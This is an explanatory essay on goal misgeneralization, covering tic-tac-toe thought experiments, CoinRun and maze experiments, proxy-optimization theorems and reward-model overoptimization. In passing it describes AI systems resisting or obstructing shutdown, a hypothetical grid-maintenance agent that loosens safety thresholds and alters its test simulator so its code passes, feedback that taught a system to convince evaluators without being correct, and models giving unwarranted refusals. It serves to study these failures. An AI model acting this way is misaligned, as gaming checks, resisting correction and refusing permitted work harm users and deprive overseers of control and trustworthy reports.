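# Reliable pursuit of a slightly wrong goal as a source of danger in AI systems

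## Goals, habits and two ways to fail outside training

An AI system learns from a limited range of situations and then has to act in others. AI safety research has paid particular attention to one way this can go wrong, in which the system keeps its skill but uses it to pursue something its designers did not intend. When a short statement of a system's goal explains its behaviour, an observer can predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried. If that goal differs slightly from the intended one, its simplicity also makes the error consistent, and the system will competently do the wrong thing wherever the two goals call for different actions. A system that runs on learned responses has no such goal to predict from, so its behaviour and mistakes are harder to foresee in unfamiliar conditions.

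The Misspecified Goal argument is a blunt version of the concern. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) stated it roughly this way in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*: very intelligent AI systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and if those goals are even slightly wrong, the systems will become adversaries of the people who built them. Shah wrote the essay to clarify the argument, and in the discussion below it he accepted the argument for any AI that has goals. He was unsure which behaviour counts as goal-directed.

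A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses actions from what it observes. A *goal-directed policy* selects whatever actions best serve a goal, so it finds new ways to pursue that goal when circumstances change. A *habit-based policy* consists of learned responses to situations and does not reassess what those responses achieve. Psychologists make a similar distinction in people and animals. *Motivational control of habits* (2025), a brain-imaging study, uses definitions from earlier work in which a stimulus triggers a habitual action, while the current value of the goal controls a goal-directed one.

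A *compact goal* is a short statement of what a system is after, from which one can predict its behaviour in many situations. "Get out of the maze" is a compact goal, unlike a list of turnings for one maze. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to achieve, and a *proxy goal* matches it in training but differs from it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the video game CoinRun, where "run to the right" was a proxy for "reach the coin" as long as the coin was at the right-hand end. The proxy and intended goals diverge after a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it meets later.

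### Three ways to play tic-tac-toe

Shah's illustration uses two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the board and the rules and runs minimax, a procedure that looks ahead through every possible continuation and picks the move with the best result it can guarantee. The other looks up its move in a table that lists one for each position. If someone filled in the table by copying the minimax program's choices, the two programs play identically, and an observer couldn't tell which is which by watching ordinary games. If the rules then change so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax program reads the new rule and still plays perfectly, while the table program makes the same moves as before and loses to any half-competent opponent.

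For Shah, ascribing a goal to a system means predicting how it will generalise. People who expect an AI with the goal of fetching coffee to resist shutdown, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off, are predicting what it will do in a situation it has never encountered.

The minimax program takes its goal from the rules, so its goal changes when the rules do. A planner with a fixed goal can show what a slightly wrong goal does. It looks ahead as thoroughly as the minimax program, but always tries to get three in a row before the opponent does. Under the ordinary rules that goal is exactly right, and the planner, the minimax program and the table all make the same moves, provided they choose between equally good moves in the same way.

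If only the winning rule is reversed, the planner does no better than the table. The two still make identical moves, because every position that can arise under the new rule could also arise under the old one, and the table stores the planner's move for each. Both complete lines when they can, which now loses the game, and both block the opponent's lines, which now helps the opponent. An observer couldn't tell from the moves whether the losing player had a bad goal or outdated habits.

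Suppose the board also grows to 4×4, and three in a row still loses. The planner moves first and takes one of the four central squares. Wherever the opponent replies, either the row or the column through that square is still clear, so the planner puts its second mark in the neighbouring central square of that row or column. The pair now has an empty square at each end. The opponent can fill only one, and the planner fills the other. Its third mark completes a line, as its goal requires, and loses the game. When it moves first, the planner will lose this way to every opponent, including one that plays at random.

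The table has no entry for any 4×4 position. The program may stop, take the first empty square, or pick a square at random, depending on how it happens to have been written. Its moves serve neither the old goal nor the new one. If it picks at random, it will win some games against a weak opponent.

The two kinds of failure differ only in situations that the system's habits don't cover. Where the habits still apply, a habit-based policy can be wrong as consistently as a goal-directed one. If a system repeats the same mistake after a small change in its surroundings, that alone is therefore poor evidence that it has a goal. Experiments can better distinguish the two when the system's old responses no longer fit and it has to find new means.

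### Why an error in a short goal spreads

The table has too few entries for the larger board. Nine squares, each holding an X, an O or nothing, allow at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, while sixteen allow at most 3¹⁶, or about 43 million. A table has to grow with the number of arrangements, but the planner's goal can be stated in the same few words for either board.

Michele Campolo (2020), in *Goals and short descriptions*, put this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Take an environment with |O| possible observations and |A| possible actions. There are |A|^|O| different policies, so writing out a typical one takes about |O| log₂|A| bits, a figure that grows with the environment. A policy π that follows from a goal is much cheaper to describe. Given the data D about the environment, which the planner reads for itself,

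K(π | D) ≤ K(planner) + K(goal) + a constant,

and nothing on the right-hand side grows when the maze or the board does. Almost any policy would fit *some* goal if one allowed goals as long and irregular as the policy itself. The useful ones are short.

Campolo compared the goal to a compressed file and the planner to the program that unpacks it into a full set of actions. A wrong entry in a lookup table spoils one move, but a mistake in the compressed file can affect any of those actions. Campolo concluded that if the goal contains any error, we should expect arbitrarily large errors in the policy.

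That claim seems too strong. An error in the goal changes only the actions on which the right and wrong goals disagree, and those may be few. For example, "three in a row" is a faultless goal until somebody changes the rules. The comparison does support a weaker claim, which is enough for the thesis: the error can affect behavior outside the situations in which the designers made it, and a bigger or more varied environment gives it more opportunities to do so. Campolo also mentioned a compromise, in which an agent generally follows a compact goal but has explicitly written responses for cases the goal would handle badly.

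### Capability and goal as separate axes

Engineers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, how well a system performs outside its training conditions. *2-D Robustness* (Vladimir Mikulik, 2019) suggests treating it as two quantities, whether the system's capabilities carry over to the new situation and whether its goal does.

| | Capability carries over | Capability does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
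| **Goal carries over** | The system does what its designers intended, as the minimax program does on any board. | Capability failure: the system aims at the right thing and misses, like a robot whose route-finding is too weak for new terrain. |
| **Goal does not carry over** | Goal misgeneralization: the system competently achieves something else, like the fixed-goal planner on the 4×4 board. | Capability failure: the system's actions serve nothing in particular, like the lookup table on the 4×4 board. |

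More robustness is always better only if it is treated as a single axis. When capability and goals have separate axes, robust capability helps only to the extent that the goal is also right. Mikulik thought that people might prefer some systems to become totally confused in a new situation rather than competently pursue the wrong objective. He gave the example of an agent that can obstruct its own shutdown only if its skills extend to situations in which people try to switch it off.

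A single trained agent can show both failures. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that varied and that it did not know in advance. It earned a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, it was often accompanied by an expert bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. When the researchers later flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead left the view alone and replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but followed the new bot and was penalised repeatedly. It scored far below a policy of random moves, even though it could observe its own past rewards and so had the information it needed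 to change course. The same policy produced both results, so the type of failure depends on how conditions change as well as on the system.

Definitions of goal misgeneralization differ a little. Langosco and colleagues say it occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new setting because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. Shah and colleagues add that the system must also be capable of the intended goal there, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to perform the task. The tic-tac-toe planner meets this condition because changing one line of its program would make it play the reversed game perfectly, but the lookup table does not because it would need millions of new entries for the larger board.

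The distinction between the two axes is open to dispute. Mikulik conceded that neither has an obvious measure. In the discussion of his post, one reader asked why an image classifier's failure on a picture of a panda counts as a failure of capability rather than of objective, if its objective is to classify pandas accurately. Another replied with the example of robots that plan by searching for routes. Engineers write the reward by hand, so the goal is known, and in new terrain the search is too weak to find a good route. But an onlooker who assumed that the robot planned perfectly and inferred its goal from its movements would get the goal wrong. Telling incompetence from a wrong goal requires information beyond behaviour, such as knowledge of how the system works or the results of retraining it.

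People often use the same division to break down what a good outcome from AI requires. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Evan Hubinger (2020) proposed that an agent will take no harmful actions if it has both "intent alignment" (perfectly pursuing the goal implied by its behaviour would do no harm) and "capability robustness" (it pursues that goal well even in new situations). Shah doubted that the two divide cleanly, because he expected performance to rise smoothly with more data and computing power.

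### What it takes to have a goal

A system can behave this way without containing a goal that an engineer could point to. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that the best chess computers of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. An opponent could predict their moves better by working out the most rational move, given the rules and aims of chess. Predicting moves this way doesn't imply that the machine really has desires, but it does assume that the machine's design is close to optimal, and Dennett warned that the predictions fail where the design is weak. Habits are one such weakness, since they can keep producing moves that no longer serve the aim.

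In this usage, a goal is a description of behaviour, and a short description can fit a very complex system. One reader of Campolo's essay gave the example of a chess program that learns by playing against itself. The code that recognises checkmate might take 100 bytes, the training code 50,000, and the finished network a billion. "Win at chess" may predict that network's play well without being written anywhere inside it. Some researchers want a stricter definition. In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Abram Demski (2021) argued that "intent" should refer to an objective the system represents internally, because a goal inferred from behaviour is already a fact about what the system does.

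*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises a more sweeping objection. A mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its path is consistent with all three. In a maze with no cheese, wandering aimlessly is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. The paper concludes that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and that no objective measure exists. A good fit may be enough for predicting behaviour, provided it holds in new situations. But the mouse example also shows how a proxy goal can go unnoticed. If the cheese is always in the same corner, a mouse that has learned to find cheese behaves the same as one that has learned to go to that corner, until somebody moves the cheese.

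Shah's own doubt was about what it shows when a goal fits a system's behaviour. People may describe a system as pursuing a goal only because they know too little to describe it better, which gives them no good reason to extend the description to extreme circumstances. They have some reason to extend it if the goal has accurately predicted the system's behaviour across many new situations, and the Misspecified Goal argument requires that kind of accurate prediction.

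Most systems lie somewhere between the planner and the lookup table. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a neural network to copy the moves that the chess engine Stockfish chose in more than 500 million positions. They then had it play Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. Stockfish cannot play Horde, because its goal is checkmate and White has no king to checkmate, so the researchers used an engine written for variants. The network made legal moves about 96% of the time. It won 31 of its 250 games as White and rather more as Black, though it still finished last, behind five weak settings of the variant engine. The network does not look ahead, but unlike a lookup table, it could still apply its habits well beyond the positions it was trained on,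 and its play got worse without becoming arbitrary.

Agents built on language models can also mix goals with habits. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one of these agents walk across a grid to a marked square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and got through every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The agent still reached the square in about 99% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. Other grids had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. There the agent picked up the key in about two thirds of runs, and it reached the square slightly less often than on identical grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). The most likely explanation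 is that the agent has a learned response to keys on top of a policy that mostly serves the goal. However, a minor second goal of collecting keys would produce much the same behaviour, and Arghal and colleagues argue that researchers need to examine an agent's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

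## How training produces a slightly wrong goal

If the cheese is always in the same corner, a trainer who rewards a mouse for reaching the cheese also rewards it for going to that corner. Similarly, training an AI system can favour one goal over another only in situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour. For a proxy goal and the intended goal, such situations are rare or absent in training.

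### Why good behaviour in training leaves the goal open

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its policy to make the more rewarding actions more likely. The reward depends on what the agent did, not on the goal behind it. In CoinRun, running right and heading for the coin therefore earned the same rewards as long as the coin was at the right-hand end. More training on such levels makes an agent better at reaching that end, but adds no information about which goal it should have.

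When several goals would earn the same reward in training, which one the system learns depends on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others. This bias comes from things like the structure of its neural network, the training algorithm and the form in which it receives observations.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, worked out how a small initial leaning can grow. They model a system as a mixture of fixed policies. With probability wᵢ it acts on policy i, which earns an average reward rᵢ in training, so the mixture as a whole earns J = Σ wᵢrᵢ. Each probability depends on an adjustable score ηᵢ, through wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ), and training moves the scores in the direction that raises J fastest. This gives

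dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − J).

A policy's score rises if the policy earns more than the current average, and it rises faster if the policy is already likely. Suppose an agent starts out running right 30% of the time, heading for the coin 10% of the time, and wandering the rest of the time. Wandering earns nothing and the other two policies earn 10 each, so J is 4. The score for running right then rises at a rate of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and the score for heading for the coin at 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. Both policies become more likely as wandering becomes less likely, but running right also increases its lead over heading for the coin, even though the two earn the same. The calculation doesn't include what either policy would do in other situations. This model simplifies real training, which also changes the policies themselves.

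To show the effect in a language model, Barzdukas and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to answer as either of two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone raised the model's accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions under the two labels were identical. The model could still answer B questions, but training had selected Alice, whose refusals didn't reduce the model's reward because no B questions came up. The set-up is highly artificial, but it separates what training rewards from what a developer might hope comes along with it.

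Training can also produce a policy that pursues a proxy when the proxy sometimes conflicts with the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers training in which the two goals conflict in a share α of the levels, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the levels without a conflict and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training stops at a policy whose average return is within some margin ε of the best. The proof shows that training can stop at the proxy policy if α ≤ ε, but whether it does depends on inductive bias.

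### When a proxy is likely to win

Langosco and colleagues suggested that goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. First, training must be diverse enough to produce robust skills. Agents that train on too narrow a range of levels tend to memorise sequences of moves, so they fail in a new level, as the tic-tac-toe table did on the larger board. Second, some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not in the new situation. Without the correlation in training, an agent that pursued the proxy would have done badly there.

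Both conditions are easy to meet. Developers deliberately vary the training to make skills robust, and complicated environments contain many things that tend to accompany success. An agent could still learn the intended goal when both conditions are met. Langosco and colleagues expected the agent to learn the proxy instead when the proxy is easier to learn, which might be because it depends on simpler features or on features the network learns faster. For example, "right" is the same direction in every level, whereas a coin is a small object that the network has to distinguish from the scenery.

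The proxy may also provide denser feedback, because the agent makes progress on it more often. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but people care more about food and love than about maximising the number of their descendants. People eat every day but rarely have children, so an appetite for food is much easier to tune than a desire for descendants. Earlier work that Langosco and colleagues cite also found that agents with limited experience or computing power often do better on the true reward if they train on a proxy for it.

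### The experiments of 2022

Researchers had discussed this problem for years before Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations of it in deep reinforcement learning. They adapted games from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels at random, and typically trained each agent on 100,000 levels. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen. The reward in every game was exactly what the designers intended.

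In CoinRun, the agent earns points only by collecting the coin, which is worth 10. When the researchers moved the coin from its training position beside the right-hand wall, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The coin had some influence, because the agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further.

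A little variety in training helped less in a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese. Agents that had always found the cheese in the upper right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. The agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large, probably because a mouse that heads for the corner ends up close to the cheese anyway and loses little reward. Always running right loses an agent much more reward when the coin is placed at random.

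In another version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random location instead of cheese. The researchers then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). This is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to pursue lines rather than yellow things, and the training did not distinguish between those goals.

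The agent seems to prefer colour to shape, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found another explanation after training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, and the network receives the red, green and blue parts of the image as three separate grids of numbers. It can therefore find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green one. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents took the line and others took the gem. These agents differed only in their random seed, the number that fixed their initial weights and the levels they trained on. How strongly an agent preferred green lines to red ones explained 56% of the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line, so the choice of grid accounts for much of the behaviour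 but not all of it. "Go to yellow things" was a reasonable summary of the original agent, but it would have given wrong predictions for many of these agents.

Other research has found more consistency in what agents learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Some agents learned one goal and others learned two in succession. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did. Training did not enforce consistent choices across pairs, but when the researchers gave each object a single score per agent, these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

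The order of training also affected what agents valued. Agents continued to value features of their first goal after learning the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, agents put less value on the second goal's new features. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. A version they fitted only to agents trained on one goal also worked for agents trained on two. But they ran each training sequence only once, so we can learn little from their results about the differences between seeds that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

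In the last of the 2022 games, the proxy, collecting keys, was a means to the intended goal, opening chests. The agent earned a reward for every chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up another key was always useful. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues thought denser feedback might explain why it had come to value keys for their own sake.

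### Parts that disagree

"Collect keys" and "run right" are an observer's summaries, and some parts of a trained system may not fit them. The algorithm that trained these agents uses an *actor*, the policy that chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The algorithm reinforces actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from CoinRun. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than earlier, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right, whereas an actor with the critic's aim would have stopped at the wall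 or turned back after passing through. The reward was for the coin, but the critic had learned to value being at the wall and the actor had learned to run right.

The mismatch between the critic and the actor shows that training can introduce a proxy at more than one point. Even a critic that had learned the right values might have trained an actor with the wrong goal. The mismatch is not a conflict within the finished policy, because the critic does not affect the agent's actions after training.

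*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence of mixed goals inside a policy. It examined one of the cheese-seeking agents, which had been trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5×5 area at the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Its choice depended partly on the layout, and the researchers could predict the outcome 82% of the time from three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the paths divided. They also found that 11 of the 128 grids of numbers at one intermediate stage of the network's calculations tracked the position of the cheese. Changing a single number in one of those grids often sent the agent somewhere else.

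This agent had learned both to go to the cheese and to go to the corner, and which it did depended on the situation. The two rarely conflicted in training, so together they looked like a single goal. Even the more accurate of the two single-goal descriptions would have been wrong in nearly three mazes out of ten. A short description of a policy's goal can therefore be useful and still omit much of what the policy learned in training.

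### A wrong reward and a wrongly learned goal

In all these experiments the reward was right, but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. A system can also learn a wrong goal because the reward itself was wrong, which researchers call *goal misspecification*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct, without making it correct more often.

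Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by the reward the system earns. If a system behaves badly in a new situation but still earns a high reward, the reward was wrong, whereas goal misgeneralization leads to a low reward. This test works well for CoinRun, where anyone can check whether the agent got the coin. It is harder to apply when the reward comes from people's ratings of a limited set of examples, because it may not be clear what reward an unfamiliar case would get. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two problems can also occur together, since developers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then learn a distorted version of it.

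The distinction matters for prevention, since correcting the reward doesn't help if the reward was already correct and the agent learned the wrong goal from it. It matters much less for what happens afterwards, because the result is a capable system with a proxy goal either way.

### How often training produces a proxy

The 2022 experiments were designed to produce the failure, which limits what they can show about how often it occurs. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, Hadshar (2023) considered the evidence for misspecified goals strong but the evidence for goal misgeneralization speculative. All the examples she found were demonstrations rather than deployed systems, some relied on crude differences between training and testing, and none had caused real-world harm. She also argued that behaviour alone can't establish that a system has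 learned a goal. A wrong goal also often looks like incompetence. For example, doctors tend to photograph malignant tumours next to a ruler, and an image classifier that has learned to associate rulers with malignancy will be bad at diagnosis. People are unlikely to deploy a system that fails so visibly.

Her objection about frequency was fair. An experimenter who always puts the cheese in one corner during training and then moves it shows only that agents can learn to go to the corner. Her point about behaviour is now weaker, at least for the one network whose internals Mini and colleagues examined. Visible incompetence may keep systems with badly wrong goals out of use, but it doesn't protect against slightly wrong goals, which pass the tests that developers think to run.

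Later experiments have measured how much contrary evidence it takes to stop an agent from pursuing a proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal differed. In two of the games, agents under standard training pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent it. These figures and the 2% in CoinRun suggest that no single threshold holds across tasks. The results also partly address Hadshar's complaint about crude differences, because they show that an agent can still pursue a proxy after training that includes some examples against it.

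In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. They took a model with 7 billion parameters that could search the web or run Python code, and trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. In each training run, they attached an irrelevant cue to one of the two types. After training the model with a tag resembling a web-index entry on the factual questions, they put the same tag on school mathematics problems. The model searched the web on 40% of these problems, compared with 1% when the tag was absent. Its accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without), so a developer who looked only at the answers would have missed the extra searches.

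The model learned such a shortcut only for search, the tool it had learned to use well. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its mathematics barely improved. Cues attached to the mathematics problems had little effect on its use of Python. This fits the condition that a system needs robust skills before it can misapply them. The cue's meaning also mattered. Tags that suggested programming produced almost no extra searches, even when they accompanied the factual questions. Yang and colleagues also varied how often one of the cues appeared with search questions. The model learned the shortcut when at least 80% of the training examples with that cue were search questions, but not when 70% were. These results come from one small model, with a single run for each condition.

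Commercial models that nobody set up to fail also learn unintended lessons of this kind. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5+8=13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The researchers built an automated search for such behaviour and ran it on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For four of the six commercial models, all 75 prompts returned by the search for unwarranted refusals produced one, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Most kinds of failure persisted at rates of tens of percent when the researchers rephrased the prompts, so they weren't flukes of wording. In Tülu 3, whose training data is public, the researchers traced many failures to accidental patterns in that data.

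The search targets prompts that cause trouble, so its percentages don't show how often ordinary users meet the problem. The failures also look more like misplaced habits than wrong goals. A model that contradicts a correct sum, or searches the web because of a tag, is giving a learned response to a feature of the prompt. Neither study tested whether the model would find another way to achieve the same result if that response stopped working. The evidence that training teaches language models unintended lessons is therefore stronger than the evidence that those lessons are goals.

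## How competence turns a small error into a large loss

If training leaves a system with a slightly wrong goal, how much harm the error does depends on how well the rest of the system works. A system that plans has a goal that scores outcomes, a world model that predicts what actions will lead to, and a planner that searches for the actions whose predicted outcome scores best. PlaNet, a reinforcement-learning agent from 2018, has this structure. It generates many possible action sequences, predicts their results with a learned transition model, and estimates the reward for those results with a learned reward model.

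A system with a poor model of the world makes plans that don't have the effects it predicted, and one with a poor planner overlooks better plans. Developers can reduce both problems with more data and computing power, but this doesn't correct the goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, pointed out that a better transition model should normally make capability failures rarer. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the policy now plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Its earlier incompetence had limited the harm by making it less likely to reach that goal.

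### Dividing 100 units

Someone has a system divide 100 units of a resource between two uses, with x units going to one and y to the other. Both uses have diminishing returns, and the true value of a split is ln x + ln y, but the system's proxy goal counts only ln x.

| Split (x/y) | Proxy | True value | Loss compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/90 | 2.30 | 6.80 | 1.02 |
| 40/60 | 3.69 | 7.78 | 0.04 |
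| 50/50 | 3.91 | 7.82 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 4.09 | 7.78 | 0.04 |
| 90/10 | 4.50 | 6.80 | 1.02 |
| 99/1 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 3.23 |
| 99.9/0.1 | 4.60 | 2.30 | 5.52 |

As long as x has less than half, giving it more raises both the proxy and the true value, so a designer who tested only such splits would find nothing wrong with the proxy. Beyond an even split, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls. Each unit of a small transfer from y to x adds about 1/x to the true value and subtracts about 1/y, so at 99/1 it subtracts 99 times as much as it adds. Going from 99/1 to 99.9/0.1 raises the proxy by 0.009 and lowers the true value by 2.29. A planner that maximizes the proxy still makes the transfer, and the loss has no limit unless something stops y from approaching zero.

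A habit that varies between 40/60 and 60/40 never loses more than 0.04. A system that picks x at random between 0 and 100 gets an average true value of 2(ln 100 − 1), or about 7.21, which is better than the planner gets at 90/10 or any more extreme split. A planner too weak to find a split more extreme than 60/40 would also lose no more than 0.04. Improving its search until it finds 99.9/0.1 multiplies that loss by more than a hundred, even though its goal stays the same.

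This proxy leaves out half of what matters, and its error is slight only in its early effects. Competence does far more damage with a proxy that omits something than with one that gets the balance a little wrong. With ln x + 0.9 ln y, a perfect planner chooses about 52.6/47.4 and loses 0.003, and further skill can't increase the loss because the planner has already reached the proxy's best point. If the weight on y falls to 0.1, the loss grows to 1.11.

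### Proxies that leave something out

The two-way split is a small case of a general result. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes that people want more of. A function U(s) gives the true value of a state s. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and because C increases with every attribute, raising one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The system receives a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and increases with each of them, and it keeps increasing the proxy for as long as it can.

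Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could score higher by lowering it a little and using what that frees up to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, so the state would not be final.

Ending at the floor need not be a disaster, because the floor may be high enough to be acceptable. The second theorem identifies when it is a disaster. Suppose that for every level of value u, the states that are both possible and worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then for any u, however low, and any proxy of this kind, full optimization will eventually bring the true value down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor.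 Conversely, if the condition on states fails, a system can fully optimize some incomplete proxy without such a loss.

Diminishing returns are one common reason the condition holds. As an attribute grows, each additional unit adds less value relative to the room it takes up, while each unit of the attributes that shrink to make room becomes more valuable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. In the simulation, the true value rises at first, levels off and then falls. Using any other pair of attributes as the proxy also ends in a loss.

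The theorem describes where unlimited optimization ends up but gives no rate, so a developer can't use it to work out how much a real proxy can be optimized before it fails. It also assumes that all the attributes compete under one constraint. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead asked how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain to be safe for a very capable agent to pursue.

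They start from two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained network will most likely fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. A robot that understands its environment thoroughly and maximizes an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold V† that lies between these two cases. To stay above the threshold, the proxy r̂ must carry at least this much information about the true reward r*:

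I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ v).

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The number v is slightly above the value of maximizing an arbitrary goal, and D measures how different two coins are if they land heads with probabilities V† and v. If p is one in a million, V† is 0.5 and v is 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes.

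A developer could easily supply that much. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be vastly larger, because specifying a single outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of alternatives in case the first ones can't be achieved. Their conclusion rests on these rough guesses. The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so feedback on one outcome doesn't help in judging another. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be impractical under a second version of the theorem, which lets similar outcomes share a value.

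A coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid could cause a large loss by pursuing a slightly wrong goal. Suppose it is rewarded for keeping the number of outages low and for code that passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes greatly increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The danger depends on the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random would struggle to get even one change to the code accepted.

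### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimizes a proxy too far, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then optimize the language model to score well on it. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of those labels to serve as proxies.

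They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, a simple kind of planning, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The other method was reinforcement learning. To measure the amount of optimization, they used the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With d as its square root, the gold score relative to the starting point follows

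R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α determines the early gain and β the later decline. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Beyond the peak, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, which is called *overoptimization*. For best-of-n, the gain is back to zero at twice the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

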